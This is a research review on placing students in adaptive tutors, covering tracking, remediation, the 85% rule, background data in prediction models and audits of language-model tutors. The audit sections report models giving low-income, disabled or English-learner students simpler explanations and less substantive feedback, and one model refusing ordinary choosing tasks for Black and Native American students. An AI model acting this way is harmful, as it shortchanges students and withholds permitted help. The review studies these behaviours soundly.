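In 2014, by contrast, San Francisco made nearly all students wait until ninth grade to take algebra. Huffaker, Sarah Novicoff and Dee found that enrolment in college-level mathematics courses at the city's high schools fell by about 15% at first, while large gaps between racial groups remained. Making students who were ready for algebra wait did little to help the others.

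### Students in the wrong place

Schools need to know students' skill levels to give them suitable work, and they often misjudge them. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida district that used to rely on parents and teachers to nominate children for gifted classes. In 2005 it began testing every second-grader. The standard for admission stayed the same, but the shares of poor, Black and Hispanic children in the programme rose sharply. Under the old system, many children who could have met the standard were never nominated.

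Card and Giuliano then looked at who gained from the separate, harder classes. Most children needed an IQ score of 130 to get in, while those from poorer families and those still learning English needed 116. Any seats left over went to the children with the best test results from the previous year. Children who just reached either IQ threshold did no better in reading or mathematics than those who just missed it, so using background to lower the threshold produced no measurable gain in achievement. The children admitted for their test results did gain, and the gains were concentrated among Black and Hispanic children, whose scores rose by about half a standard deviation.

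Many American colleges make a similar decision when they use a test to send some new students to remedial courses, which cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, randomly assigned 12,526 students at seven New York community colleges to one of two placement systems. One used a cut-off on the usual test. The other used a formula that predicted each student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course from high-school grades, time since leaving school, diploma type and, at most colleges, test scores. Each college set the minimum chance a student needed to enter the college-level course.

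Of the 6,393 students placed by formula, 988 went into a higher mathematics course than they would have under the test, and 491 went into a lower one. In English, 3,136 moved up and 367 moved down. Pass rates stayed about the same. Students whom the formula placed in both subjects earned an average of 1.3 more college credits than the other group, which earned about 15.

The formula did not use race, gender or income, and Bergman and colleagues did not report what adding them would have done. They found that knowing which high school a student had attended, which could be a proxy for background, added little. High-school grades added much more, typically explaining a further 10% of the variation in who passed.

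At one college, the researchers could compare students who were equally likely to pass. The test was about 15 percentage points less likely to place a Black student in college mathematics than a comparable white student. With the formula, the gap was about 6 points. The gap for Hispanic students fell from about 14 points to 2 or less, and the gap between women and men fell from 13 points to 2. The developers reduced unequal treatment by adding more evidence of what students had done, without adding their race or gender.

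Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, followed the students for four and a half years. Students whom the formula moved up to the college-level course were about 9 percentage points more likely to complete it than similar students who stayed in the lower course. Those it moved down were 5 to 6 points less likely to complete the college-level course. If the formula had helped by matching students to the right course, the students it moved down should have gained too. Kopko and Daniels conclude that most of the benefit came from letting more people into the college-level course. An earlier report on the same experiment, CAPR's *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?*, found that students did better starting in that course whether or not the formula predicted they would succeed.

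This result complicates choosing work by predicted success. A student with a 40% chance of passing the hard course might have a lower chance of ever passing it if she has to take the easy one first. Bergman and colleagues also estimated that about 10% of students in mathematics and 6% in English would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. In mathematics, these students had better high-school grades and higher algebra scores than the rest.

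Some of the damage from remedial courses comes from how colleges work. A remedial course takes a term and costs money, and some students leave before finishing it. A tutor's review of negative numbers might take ten minutes. A tutor that requires a whole unit of easier work before the student can continue is more like a remedial course.

The experiment also exposed a problem with the data used to train such systems. A college's records show how students did in the hard course only if the college let them take it. When Bergman and colleagues built a model from those students alone, its average squared error in predicting who would pass English was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for a model that included the others. Predicting a 50% chance for everybody would have given an error of 0.25. In mathematics, the two models did about equally well. If a tutor rarely gives hard questions to certain students,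 its developer likewise has little evidence of how those students would do on them.

### Going back, or going on with help

When a student is behind, software companies face a choice between remediation and acceleration. Remediation means going back to the content she missed. Acceleration, as American schools use the term, means starting with the current grade's work and teaching missing skills when they come up. In the minus-sign example, remediation might be a unit on negative numbers. With acceleration, the girl would carry on with equations and get a short lesson on negative numbers just before an equation that needs them.

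The education organisation TNTP compared remediation with acceleration using data from Zearn, a non-profit whose mathematics platform a quarter of American elementary students use. The comparison covered 3,700 classrooms that used remediation and 2,300 that used acceleration, according to Zearn's *Learning Acceleration & Defining*. Education Week's *What's the Best Way to Address Unfinished Learning?* (2021) reports that classes that used acceleration completed 27% more grade-level lessons. TNTP's *Accelerate, Don't Remediate* adds that students in these classes struggled less, and that acceleration was particularly effective for students of color and those from low-income families.

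TNTP found that students of color and poorer students were more likely to get remediation even when they had already succeeded on grade-level content, which is the most relevant finding for an adaptive tutor. *A better equation* (Hawkins, 2021) reports that they were often twice as likely. Whoever assigned the remediation had the students' results available.

But the study is observational, and Zearn supplied both the platform and the data. *Teachers are being told to "accelerate" learning*, an unsigned critique, points out that teachers chose the approach. A teacher whose class had fallen further behind during the pandemic might have chosen remediation for that reason. The data also describe classrooms and schools, so they can't show which students in a class completed the extra lessons. The gap in remediation between types of school was about six percentage points, but TNTP's chart cut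 off its axis, which made the gap look larger. A six-point gap could still mean that one type of school used remediation twice as often as the other, if the lower rate is around 6%.

Zearn's later analysis, *Catching Up and Moving Forward*, used records of 600,000 individual students and found that those who consistently got grade-level work with support completed twice as many grade-level lessons as those who got remediation. The individual records address the complaint about classroom averages, but teachers or students may still have chosen the easier work because of difficulties that the records don't show. Counting completed lessons also favors grade-level work, because Zearn built its software around the current grade's content. A student who spends a month on last year's fractions will complete fewer of this year's lessons, even if the review helped.

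I would not want a tutor to treat acceleration as a rule for everything.

Even TNTP makes an exception for early reading. One of its vice presidents, Bailey Cato Czupryk, told Education Week that a second-grader who decodes words like a kindergartner needs intensive support. Schools also struggle to use acceleration well, and a study by TNTP and the reading platform ReadWorks adds to the evidence of this (Schwartz, 2022).

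### How hard is best

If the right work is neither too easy nor too hard, there might be an ideal success rate for a tutor to aim for. Two lines of research suggest different rates.

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make practice harder but help people remember more later. Examples include spreading practice over several days and mixing different kinds of problem. In a small 2007 experiment, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of unfamiliar solids. Students who practised one type of solid at a time got 89% right during practice, compared with 60% for students who practised the types mixed together. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% right and the mixed group got 63%.

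Rohrer and colleagues later found the same effect in ordinary classrooms, in a randomized trial of 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes. On a surprise test a month after practice ended, students who had done mixed assignments scored 61%, compared with 38% for those whose assignments had mostly covered one type of problem at a time. A tutor that judged the two kinds of practice by immediate success could easily have chosen the less effective one.

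Bjork's idea doesn't set a target success rate, though. A difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it. Mixing problems changes the kind of practice as well as the success rate, so a tutor can't get the same benefit just by choosing harder equations until the student fails 40% of them.

The "85% rule" does give a number. Robert Wilson and colleagues derived it in 2019 for a learner who has to sort things into two categories. Let Δ be how far an example lies from the boundary between the categories, so that a larger Δ means an easier example, and let β be the precision of the learner's judgement. If the errors in that judgement follow a normal curve, then

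$$\text{error rate} = \Phi(-\beta\Delta)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. The learner improves by raising β, at a speed proportional to how much a small rise would reduce the error rate:

$$\text{speed} \propto \Delta\, e^{-(\beta\Delta)^2/2}$$

Learning is fastest when βΔ equals 1. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or about 16%, so the best success rate for learning is about 84%. Very easy examples produce too few mistakes for the learner to learn much from, and on very hard ones, a little more precision hardly improves the chance of being right.

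The same formula shows how much a different target would cost.

| Success rate | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 26% |

Any success rate from 75% to 90% is nearly as good as the optimum, so a developer gains little from settling the exact figure. The optimum is about 82% if errors follow the logistic curve used in the Rasch model, and it can be 75% with a curve that allows more extreme errors. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on simulated learners and neural networks, which don't get bored, give up or read an explanation after a wrong answer.

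For practice on a single skill, the table suggests that a moderate underestimate is harmless. The underestimated student in the earlier example, who got 89% right instead of 75%, would learn slightly faster than planned. But the formula can't be used to choose which skill to practise, and a student can get 85% right on last year's fractions or, with some help, on this year's equations. Most of the harm in the research on lower tracks and remedial courses comes from the material students never reach, which a tutor can't detect from their success rate.

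### How long a placement lasts

A placement can last a long time without doing harm. The Kenyan pupils were grouped by one early measure of achievement and still gained over 18 months, probably because the lower-achieving class got teaching that suited it and worked towards the same curriculum. Fixed placement is riskier when the lower course omits what students need to move up, as in Oakes's low-track English classes, or delays it, as in the colleges.

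Schools have a practical reason to keep placements fixed, because moving a student means changing a timetable and finding a seat. An AI tutor doesn't have that constraint, so it can go back to negative numbers for five questions and then return to the equation. The trials in India support that kind of adjustment when the student's own answers have shown the gap, but they don't support starting the girl on an easier unit because of her family's income. The results for students whom the New York formula moved down also suggest a risk in making her finish that unit before she moves on.

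## Whether background adds anything once a student has answered

In the invented example earlier, a single answer was more informative about a student than her group was. Researchers who predict grades and dropout have made a similar comparison using data from real students. They build one model with background data and one without, then check which predicts better.

### Models with and without background

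In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* (EDM is educational data mining, the analysis of records from schools and learning software), Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues in 2023 compared models that used only students' background, only records of their work, or both. They did this on four public datasets. The work records were earlier results, such as test scores, and study activity, such as absences or clicks on a course website.

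The table gives the results for their more flexible type of model. The first two rows show the typical size of the model's error, so lower is better. The last two show F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the right cases with fewer false alarms.

| What the model predicted | No information | Background only | Work only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores of 12,411 Colombian engineering students (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
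| 1,044 Portuguese school grades, out of 20 (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Performance band of 480 students, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pass or fail for 22,437 Open University students (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Background did predict results in two of the datasets. For the Colombian students, it included their parents' jobs and which of 3,735 schools they had attended. Background alone reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 22%, five test scores from the end of high school reduced it by about 61%, and combining them reduced it by about 62%. Cohausz and colleagues explain that background affects results mainly through what students have learned and how much they study, so records of students' work already reflect most of its influence.

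Leaving background out of a model doesn't make its predictions equal across groups. If poorer students have had worse teaching, their earlier scores will be lower, and a tutor that uses only their answers will still set them easier work on average.

The models used background even where it didn't help. In the Portuguese data, background accounted for 26% of the total importance of the flexible model's inputs, although the model predicted slightly better without it. This can happen because family income and earlier grades are correlated. A formula based on grades alone may be about as accurate as one based on grades and income together, and the fitting process doesn't favour the first. But under the second formula, two students with the same grades get different predictions if their family incomes differ.

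Cohausz and colleagues also deleted the background terms from fitted linear models and found that this changed the predicted class for 33% of the Open University students. That probably overstates the effect of leaving background out, because a developer who did so would refit the model and the other terms would adjust. They recommend leaving background out whenever there is enough information about a student's work, but allow that it may still help when there isn't.

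### Why some studies find a gain

Other studies have found conflicting results on whether background helps. Baker and colleagues report that Kleinberg's team predicted college grades substantially better with race in the model, while a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues predicted grades substantially worse with background included. Extra information can make predictions worse if a model learns accidental patterns in old data that don't recur. Baker and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Yu's team had much more additional information about each student. They consider the general question unsettled.

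Adding a single background fact improved predictions only slightly at the Open University. Wolff, Zdrahal and colleagues (2013), in *Improving retention*, predicted which of a module's 4,397 students would fail. Adding the fact to assessment scores and website clicks raised the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.34 at the second assessment, from 0.47 to 0.49 at the third and from 0.46 to 0.47 at the fourth. At the second assessment, the model found 23% of the students who would fail instead of 21%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 73% to 62%.

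The order in which information became useful matters more for a tutor. Early in the module, clicks were the best predictor, followed by background and then assessment scores. After the third assessment, the scores became more informative. This gives the first position some support, since background predicted better than one or two scores. However, a distance-learning student may take weeks to produce two scores, while a student using a tutor can answer ten questions in the first fifteen minutes.

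The dropout study by Yu and colleagues found no gain from background, for a different reason from the one Cohausz's team gives. The main model's accuracy for online students was 75.8% with the study's four background facts and 75.6% without them. For residential students it was 83.9% either way. Yu and colleagues checked whether the other data already contained the four facts, and found this plausible only for gender. The simpler explanation was that the four facts hardly predicted dropout at that university, even on their own. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the facts might have added more at a university with wider gaps between groups.

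Adding background may fail to improve predictions because background never predicted much, or because it did and the records of students' work made it redundant. Only the second case shows that a student's work can replace background, and the Colombian data are the best example of it here.

### Different starting points, similar learning rates

A 2023 study by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues makes it less likely that a tutor can use background to predict how fast a student will learn. They analysed 1.3 million answers from 27 datasets of online practice in mathematics, science and languages, from elementary school to college. They estimated how often each student was right before any practice and how much she improved with each practice question.

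Students in the lower half began at about 55% correct and those in the upper half at about 75%, but both groups learned at similar rates, about 0.1 on the logistic scale per question, or roughly 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 practice questions to reach 80%, and a student who starts at 75% needs about 3. A teacher could easily mistake the second student's head start for learning four times as fast.

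*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found the same pattern in more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students who arrive with weak mathematics tend to do badly in college chemistry. In these data they started out knowing less, but how fast students learned barely depended on their mathematical preparation or on how much mathematics a topic involved.

Learning rates may not be quite so similar. Statistical models of this kind pull a student's estimated rate towards the average when the student has answered few questions, which can hide real differences. The rate is also measured per question, so if two students have the same rate but one takes twice as long over each question, that student learns half as much per hour. Practice software with immediate feedback may also suit students who would fall behind in a lecture.

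Neither study compared students by race or family income, so neither shows directly that those groups learn at equal rates. If rates are similar, a tutor's main job at first is to find out what a student already knows, then give more practice to those who know less. It would have no reason to expect the girl from the low-income family to learn slowly. If rates vary more than Koedinger's team found, the tutor has to estimate each student's rate, and the question is whether it can do that from the student's answers.

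### Working out a student's pace from answers

In the simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill described at the start, using separate models for slow and fast learners narrowed the gap between the shares of each group that the tutor passed too early, from about 5 percentage points to 1. The simulation defined the groups by learning speed, so this result doesn't show that separate models by background would help. A developer who sorted real students by income would put many fast learners in the slow group. The gap also narrowed partly because the tutor passed more fast learners too early.

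Simpler rules can be even more unequal. Some learning platforms have moved students on after three right answers in a row. In the same simulation, this rule passed 10.3% of slow learners too early, compared with 0.9% of fast ones. Requiring five in a row cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.02%, but raised the number of unnecessary questions per skill from four to about ten.

Doroudi and Brunskill's second simulation is stronger evidence against separate models for slow and fast learners than their first. The simulated students learned gradually, by 0.05 or 0.1 per question on the logistic scale, which is close to the rates Koedinger's team later measured, but the tutor assumed that a student either has a skill or lacks it. When the tutor declared a skill mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right, and fast learners had a 60% chance. Giving each group its own model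 left the gap just as wide, at 45% and 56%. The gap almost disappeared when the tutor used a model of gradual learning and estimated each student's ability and learning rate from that student's answers. With a target of 95%, slow learners reached 95.5% and fast learners 96.2%.

That tutor's accuracy came with extra practice. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on the students from the first simulation, who acquired each skill all at once, slow learners answered about 19 more questions per skill than they needed.

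Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, found a way to estimate pace with less waste. Their tutor carries both models, one for slow learners and one for fast, and starts out thinking either could be right. After each answer it shifts its belief towards the model that predicted the answer better. Its estimate that a student knows a skill is then an average of the two, given everything she has answered so far:

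$$P(\text{knows}) = P(\text{slow})\,P(\text{knows}\mid\text{slow}) + P(\text{fast})\,P(\text{knows}\mid\text{fast})$$

They tested this on 400 students from Doroudi and Brunskill's first simulation, half slow learners and half fast, with 20 skills to learn.

| Model the tutor used | Slow learners: skills learned | Slow learners: questions | Fast learners: skills learned | Fast learners: questions |
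|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one for each student | 97.6% | 493 | 97.2% | 121 |
| The slow learners' model for everyone | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| The fast learners' model for everyone | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| One model fitted to the mixture | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Both models, weighted by the student's answers | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

The results in the last row are nearly as good as those in the first, although nobody told that tutor which students were slow. It had to teach several skills to do this well, and with only one it did no better than the model fitted to the mixture. Students whose learning speed matched neither of its models learned 94% of the 20 skills, which is fairly good.

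In the second and third rows, the tutor misjudges in advance how fast the student learns. A fast learner treated as slow answers 50% more questions than she needs, while a slow learner treated as fast finishes early and misses more than a third of the skills.

Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend starting with any side information available about a student, which can include background, and then adapting. Their model allows a rough calculation of how long that starting information would matter. Suppose a student gets the first question on a skill wrong and the next three right. A fast learner is 4.7 times as likely as a slow one to produce that pattern. If the tutor initially gave her a 50% chance of being a fast learner, that chance rises to 82%, and to 96% once she repeats the pattern on a second skill. If the tutor initially gave her a 30% chance because of her background, it rises to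 67% and then 90%.

The tutor carries this belief about her pace into the third skill, where a standard knowledge tracer would go back to its starting estimate.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has used students' backgrounds for over a decade to help predict their chances of graduating from high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System assesses pupils in grades 6 to 9 using test scores, attendance and discipline records, along with race and eligibility for subsidised lunches. Schools see which pupils it rates as high-risk.

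In 2023 the news organisation The Markup reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. A system with that error rate can still find most of the pupils who need help. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pupils won't graduate on time, and a system flags 60 of them along with 162 of the other 900. About 73% of the pupils it flags will graduate on time. Whether these errors matter depends on what schools do with a warning.

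The state's own analysis also found that the rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about pupils who went on to graduate on time, was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. The use of race may have contributed, but the figure can't show how much, because even a model without race will usually produce more false alarms in the group with the lower graduation rate.

Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data. They found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk and might have raised graduation rates by a few percent, though they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that a much simpler rule, based only on school and district information, could direct help just as efficiently. Pupils likely to drop out are concentrated in certain schools, so a state that funds those schools will reach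 most of them without scoring individual pupils.

A supporter of the first position could cite this as some support, because the type of school a student attends is part of her background, and here it predicted well. That prediction is useful to a state deciding where to spend money, but it can't help a tutor work out which of two thirteen-year-olds in the same class needs practice with negative numbers, because both attend the same school.

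### From predicting grades to choosing a question

Most of these studies predict an exam score, a grade or a dropout months or years ahead, and in that time a student may lose a job or have to move house. Background should add even less to a tutor's prediction of whether a student will solve the next equation, but this is an inference. Tschiatschek and colleagues knew of no public dataset that combined answers from a tutor with this kind of background information. A company with both could test the inference by predicting each new student's first, second and fifth answers with and without family income, and seeing when income stops improving the predictions.

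Better predictions also don't guarantee better teaching. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a model that predicted the answers of two simulated groups of students equally well. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.67 for both. When a tutor used this model to decide when to move on, one group learned 75% of the skills and the other 29%. When the tutor used the correct model for each group, the AUCs differed (0.74 and 0.67), but both groups learned 96% of the skills.

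## What language-model tutors do when told who the student is

In a paired audit, an auditor gives a language model the same work with two descriptions of the student. In the minus-sign example, the auditor could submit the same three answers twice, first with a note that the student's family has a low income, then with a note that it has a high income. If, over many pairs, the model keeps choosing easier equations after the low-income note than after the high-income one, the note must be the cause.

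Some audits give the model only a student's background, which is all a tutor might have before the first question. Others also include an essay or a conversation. In those audits, treating students differently because of their background is harder to defend as a first estimate, since the model already has the student's own writing to go on.

### Levels, grades and bias scores

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, gave models two tasks that later audits reused. In the choosing task, a model received several explanations of the same subject at three or five levels of difficulty and picked the best one for a particular student, such as a low-income student. The researchers averaged the chosen level over many subjects. In the writing task, the model wrote an explanation itself, and the researchers calculated its readability grade, a US school grade that depends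 on the length of words and sentences. They averaged three formulas, of which the best known is Flesch–Kincaid:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A readability grade measures the language of an explanation, not the difficulty of the mathematics. If a tutor's sentences grow from ten words to twenty, the grade rises by 3.9, even if the equation is the same. Still, the grades rose with the level of the intended reader, from about 7 for a child to 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert.

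To compare groups of students, Weissburg and colleagues converted each group's average into a standardised score. For low-income students, they took the model's average level or grade, subtracted the mean for all the income groups, and divided by the standard deviation of those groups:

$$Z = \frac{\text{average for this group} - \text{mean of the groups}}{\text{standard deviation of the groups}}$$

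Mean absolute bias is the average size of these scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. Maximum difference bias is the highest score minus the lowest. An invented example shows a drawback of both measures. The table gives the average level that two models choose for students from each income group.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income | Mean absolute bias | Maximum difference bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
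| Model A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Model B | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

Model A puts rich and poor students two levels apart, while Model B puts them at nearly the same level. Their bias scores are still identical, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A developer who wants to know whether a difference matters to students needs the original levels or grades.

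### When the model knows only the background

Weissburg and colleagues tested 27 descriptions of students, covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income, with over 17,000 explanations. They used nine models and ran every experiment on three of them, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Bias scores were highest for income and disability and lowest for race and sex. Because of how the published formula works, the higher scores for income and disability don't necessarily mean larger gaps in level. But the models did treat students differently in every category, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

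The direction of the differences depended on the task. When the three main models wrote explanations, they wrote simpler ones for disabled and low-income students, in line with stereotypes. When choosing from existing explanations, Gemini and Llama tended to go against the stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote simpler explanations for disabled students but chose harder news articles for them.

This inconsistency makes it harder to defend the models' behaviour as a sensible first estimate. If GPT-4o's choices reflected an accurate estimate of what disabled students know on average, they should have moved in the same direction in both tasks. The chosen level may also be a poor measure of a model's expectations, because many models chose easier texts for students described as experts than the researchers had anticipated.

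Some differences were unrelated to level. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with a trade of apples for oranges, and to a high-income student with international business. Models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the request was in English and gave no indication that the student could read Spanish. In the choosing task, Llama refused to pick an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students, and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. It may have been avoiding a stereotype, but getting no explanation leaves a student worse off than getting an easy one.

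The prompt also encouraged models to use background. It asked for the best explanation "for the student's experience and prior knowledge" but gave only a label such as "low-income", so a model following the instruction had to guess what the label implied. The audit therefore shows what models do when a developer asks them to personalise from a label, which is a realistic mistake, but it doesn't show that they would do the same without being asked.

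Newer models have not been reliably fairer. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) repeated the choosing task with eight models and scored each one's fairness from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.68 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.67, but the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43, and o4-mini, which works through problems step by step before answering, scored 0.25. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.87, and an even smaller model scored lowest, at 0.20. The scores come from the same two bias measures, so they don't give the size of the gaps either.

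### How large the gaps are

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) reported gaps in grades. They wrote 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students, each combining facts such as income, disability, type of college, and caste or race. They tested four models, three from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-32B) and one from 2025 (GPT-OSS 20B). The models explained the same problems while only the student profile changed.

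All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than they gave low-income students, in both countries. The table shows some average readability grades for GPT-4o-mini on problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

| Comparison | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, Indian profiles | 11.11 | 10.68 | 0.43 |
| High and low income, American profiles | 11.23 | 10.62 | 0.61 |
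| Not disabled and disabled, American profiles | 11.33 | 10.57 | 0.76 |

These gaps are modest. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, 0.43 of a grade is about one extra word per sentence, which few students would notice. The gaps grew when profiles combined several disadvantages. High-income students at one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology got explanations 1.15 grades more complex than low-income students at state colleges. Between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, the gap reached 2.55 grades, equivalent to more than six extra words per sentence. A tutor would need a long profile to produce the largest gap, but a school's enrolment record may well contain that much detail.

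Race or caste on its own mostly had no statistically significant effect. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o wrote simpler explanations for students described as partly Hispanic than for white students. Developers may have done more to train out racial bias than income bias, though the audit did not test this. Disability had mixed effects. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually wrote simpler explanations for disabled students with Indian profiles, while GPT-OSS 20B wrote more complex ones.

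The Indian profiles also gave the language of a student's schooling, either English or a regional language such as Hindi. Most of the models wrote simpler explanations for students who had not been taught in English. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English could help students with limited English, but object that the models inferred a student's proficiency from the profile without evidence. Under the third position, shorter sentences are acceptable support if the mathematics stays the same. A developer can't tell whether it has from a readability grade, because an explanation that leaves out the hard step may score the same as one that puts it in plain words.

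The choosing task tests mathematical difficulty better when the options are problems. Weissburg and colleagues ran it with worked competition problems at five levels and found patterns similar to those for ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of problems and found the largest income effect in Qwen, when it was prompted to choose as if it were the Indian student described. The gap between high- and low-income profiles was 0.81 standard deviations, which would put the average choice for a high-income student above about 79% of the choices for low-income students. So at least one model changed the difficulty of the mathematics as well as the wording, even though it had no information about what these students could do.

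### When the model also has the student's essay

A model that has a student's essay doesn't need to guess how well she writes. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested whether descriptions of the student still affected the feedback. They asked four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders as a middle-school English teacher would. They then submitted the same essays again with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student was an English language learner.

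In feedback to students described as English learners, models used words such as "spelling", "verb", "tense" and "vocabulary" more often, and "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. In the phone-ban example, this pattern would make the tutor more likely to give the reply that corrects "importante" and never asks for evidence.

Feedback for students described as Black used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often than feedback for students described as white, and used "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear" less often. This is closer to the reply that praises a strong voice and asks for no revisions, and it resembles the positive feedback bias and feedback withholding that researchers have found in human teachers. Students described as Hispanic got more comments on language and fewer on argument, much like English learners, although the models had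 no information about their home language. Feedback for students with a learning disability used "easier", "shorter" and "simpler" more often. Girls got comments such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and boys got more requests for evidence.

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description, then calculated what share of the feedback's words came from that list. They left out common words such as "the" and words about the essay topic.

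| Description added | Share of listed words with no description | Increase when the description was added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |

The 180% increase for Black students amounts to about two extra words in every hundred. The increase for English learners is smaller in relative terms, at 78%, but amounts to twice as many extra words because it starts from a higher baseline.

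The method also exaggerates the increases, because the researchers chose words that were unusually common in the feedback for each description and then counted them in the same feedback. Some increase was almost guaranteed. The word lists for race and gender were also less stable than those for learning needs and motivation. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, only 24% to 38% of the top words for race and gender matched between topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. The evidence that models corrected more grammar for English learners is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular word about race.

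Counting words can't show whether a comment was right. A model might use the word "evidence" less often because it words a request for a fact or an example differently. Tan and colleagues read samples of the feedback to check their interpretation, and concluded that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. A stronger test would have teachers rate the comments without knowing how the student was described.

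Descriptions of the student's achievement affected models' feedback differently from most descriptions of background. Models were terser and corrected more errors when told that the student did not meet academic standards. They praised the same essay more and suggested ways to develop it when told that the student exceeded those standards. An old grade in a student's profile could therefore lead a tutor to misjudge a new essay, even if the profile contains nothing about background.

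Tan and colleagues think that treating students differently may be better than "blindness" to who they are, provided that developers state the approach and teachers can check it. This view is compatible with the third position, but the models' behaviour was not. The models offered English learners help with language but said less about their arguments, when they could have done both.

### Whole conversations with a tutor

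*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five tutors in whole conversations, of up to ten turns, about questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Another language model played the student and was told to struggle, make mistakes and often ask for the answer. A sentence in the tutor's prompt gave the student's gender, family income, first language or immigration background. Unlike the prompt used by Weissburg and colleagues, this one did not ask the tutor to suit the student's experience or prior knowledge.

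The five tutors were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen trained for teaching), DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of the audits described here, so none of these audits tested the models available in late 2026.

Another language model judged whether each tutor recognised the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with something to do, and softened its corrections. On a sample of 180 turns, it agreed closely with three human researchers. The questions were fixed, so the audit tested support and feedback but not task difficulty.

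For each question, Zhao and colleagues compared a tutor's scores with two descriptions of the student, for example one with English as a first language and one without. They ranked the differences by size and calculated

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

where $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks that favour one group and $W^-$ the sum of those that favour the other. If the differences balance out, *r* is 0. If all of them favour the same group, *r* is 1 or −1. The researchers treat anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter.

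The largest effects were from first language and immigration in physics. Averaged over the five behaviours, ignoring signs, first language had an effect of 0.28 for DeepSeek and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, and immigration had an effect of 0.22 for DeepSeek. The averages over all tutors and subjects were much closer together. First language still had the largest average effect, at 0.12, followed by family income and immigration at 0.10 each and gender at 0.08.

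These averages ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, so random errors don't cancel out and even a perfectly fair tutor would average above zero. The individual results were uncertain by at least 0.10 in either direction, so chance alone would produce an average of about 0.04. Most of the averages are well above that, but Llama 3.1 8B's average for gender in mathematics, 0.041, is no larger than chance would produce for a tutor that ignored gender.

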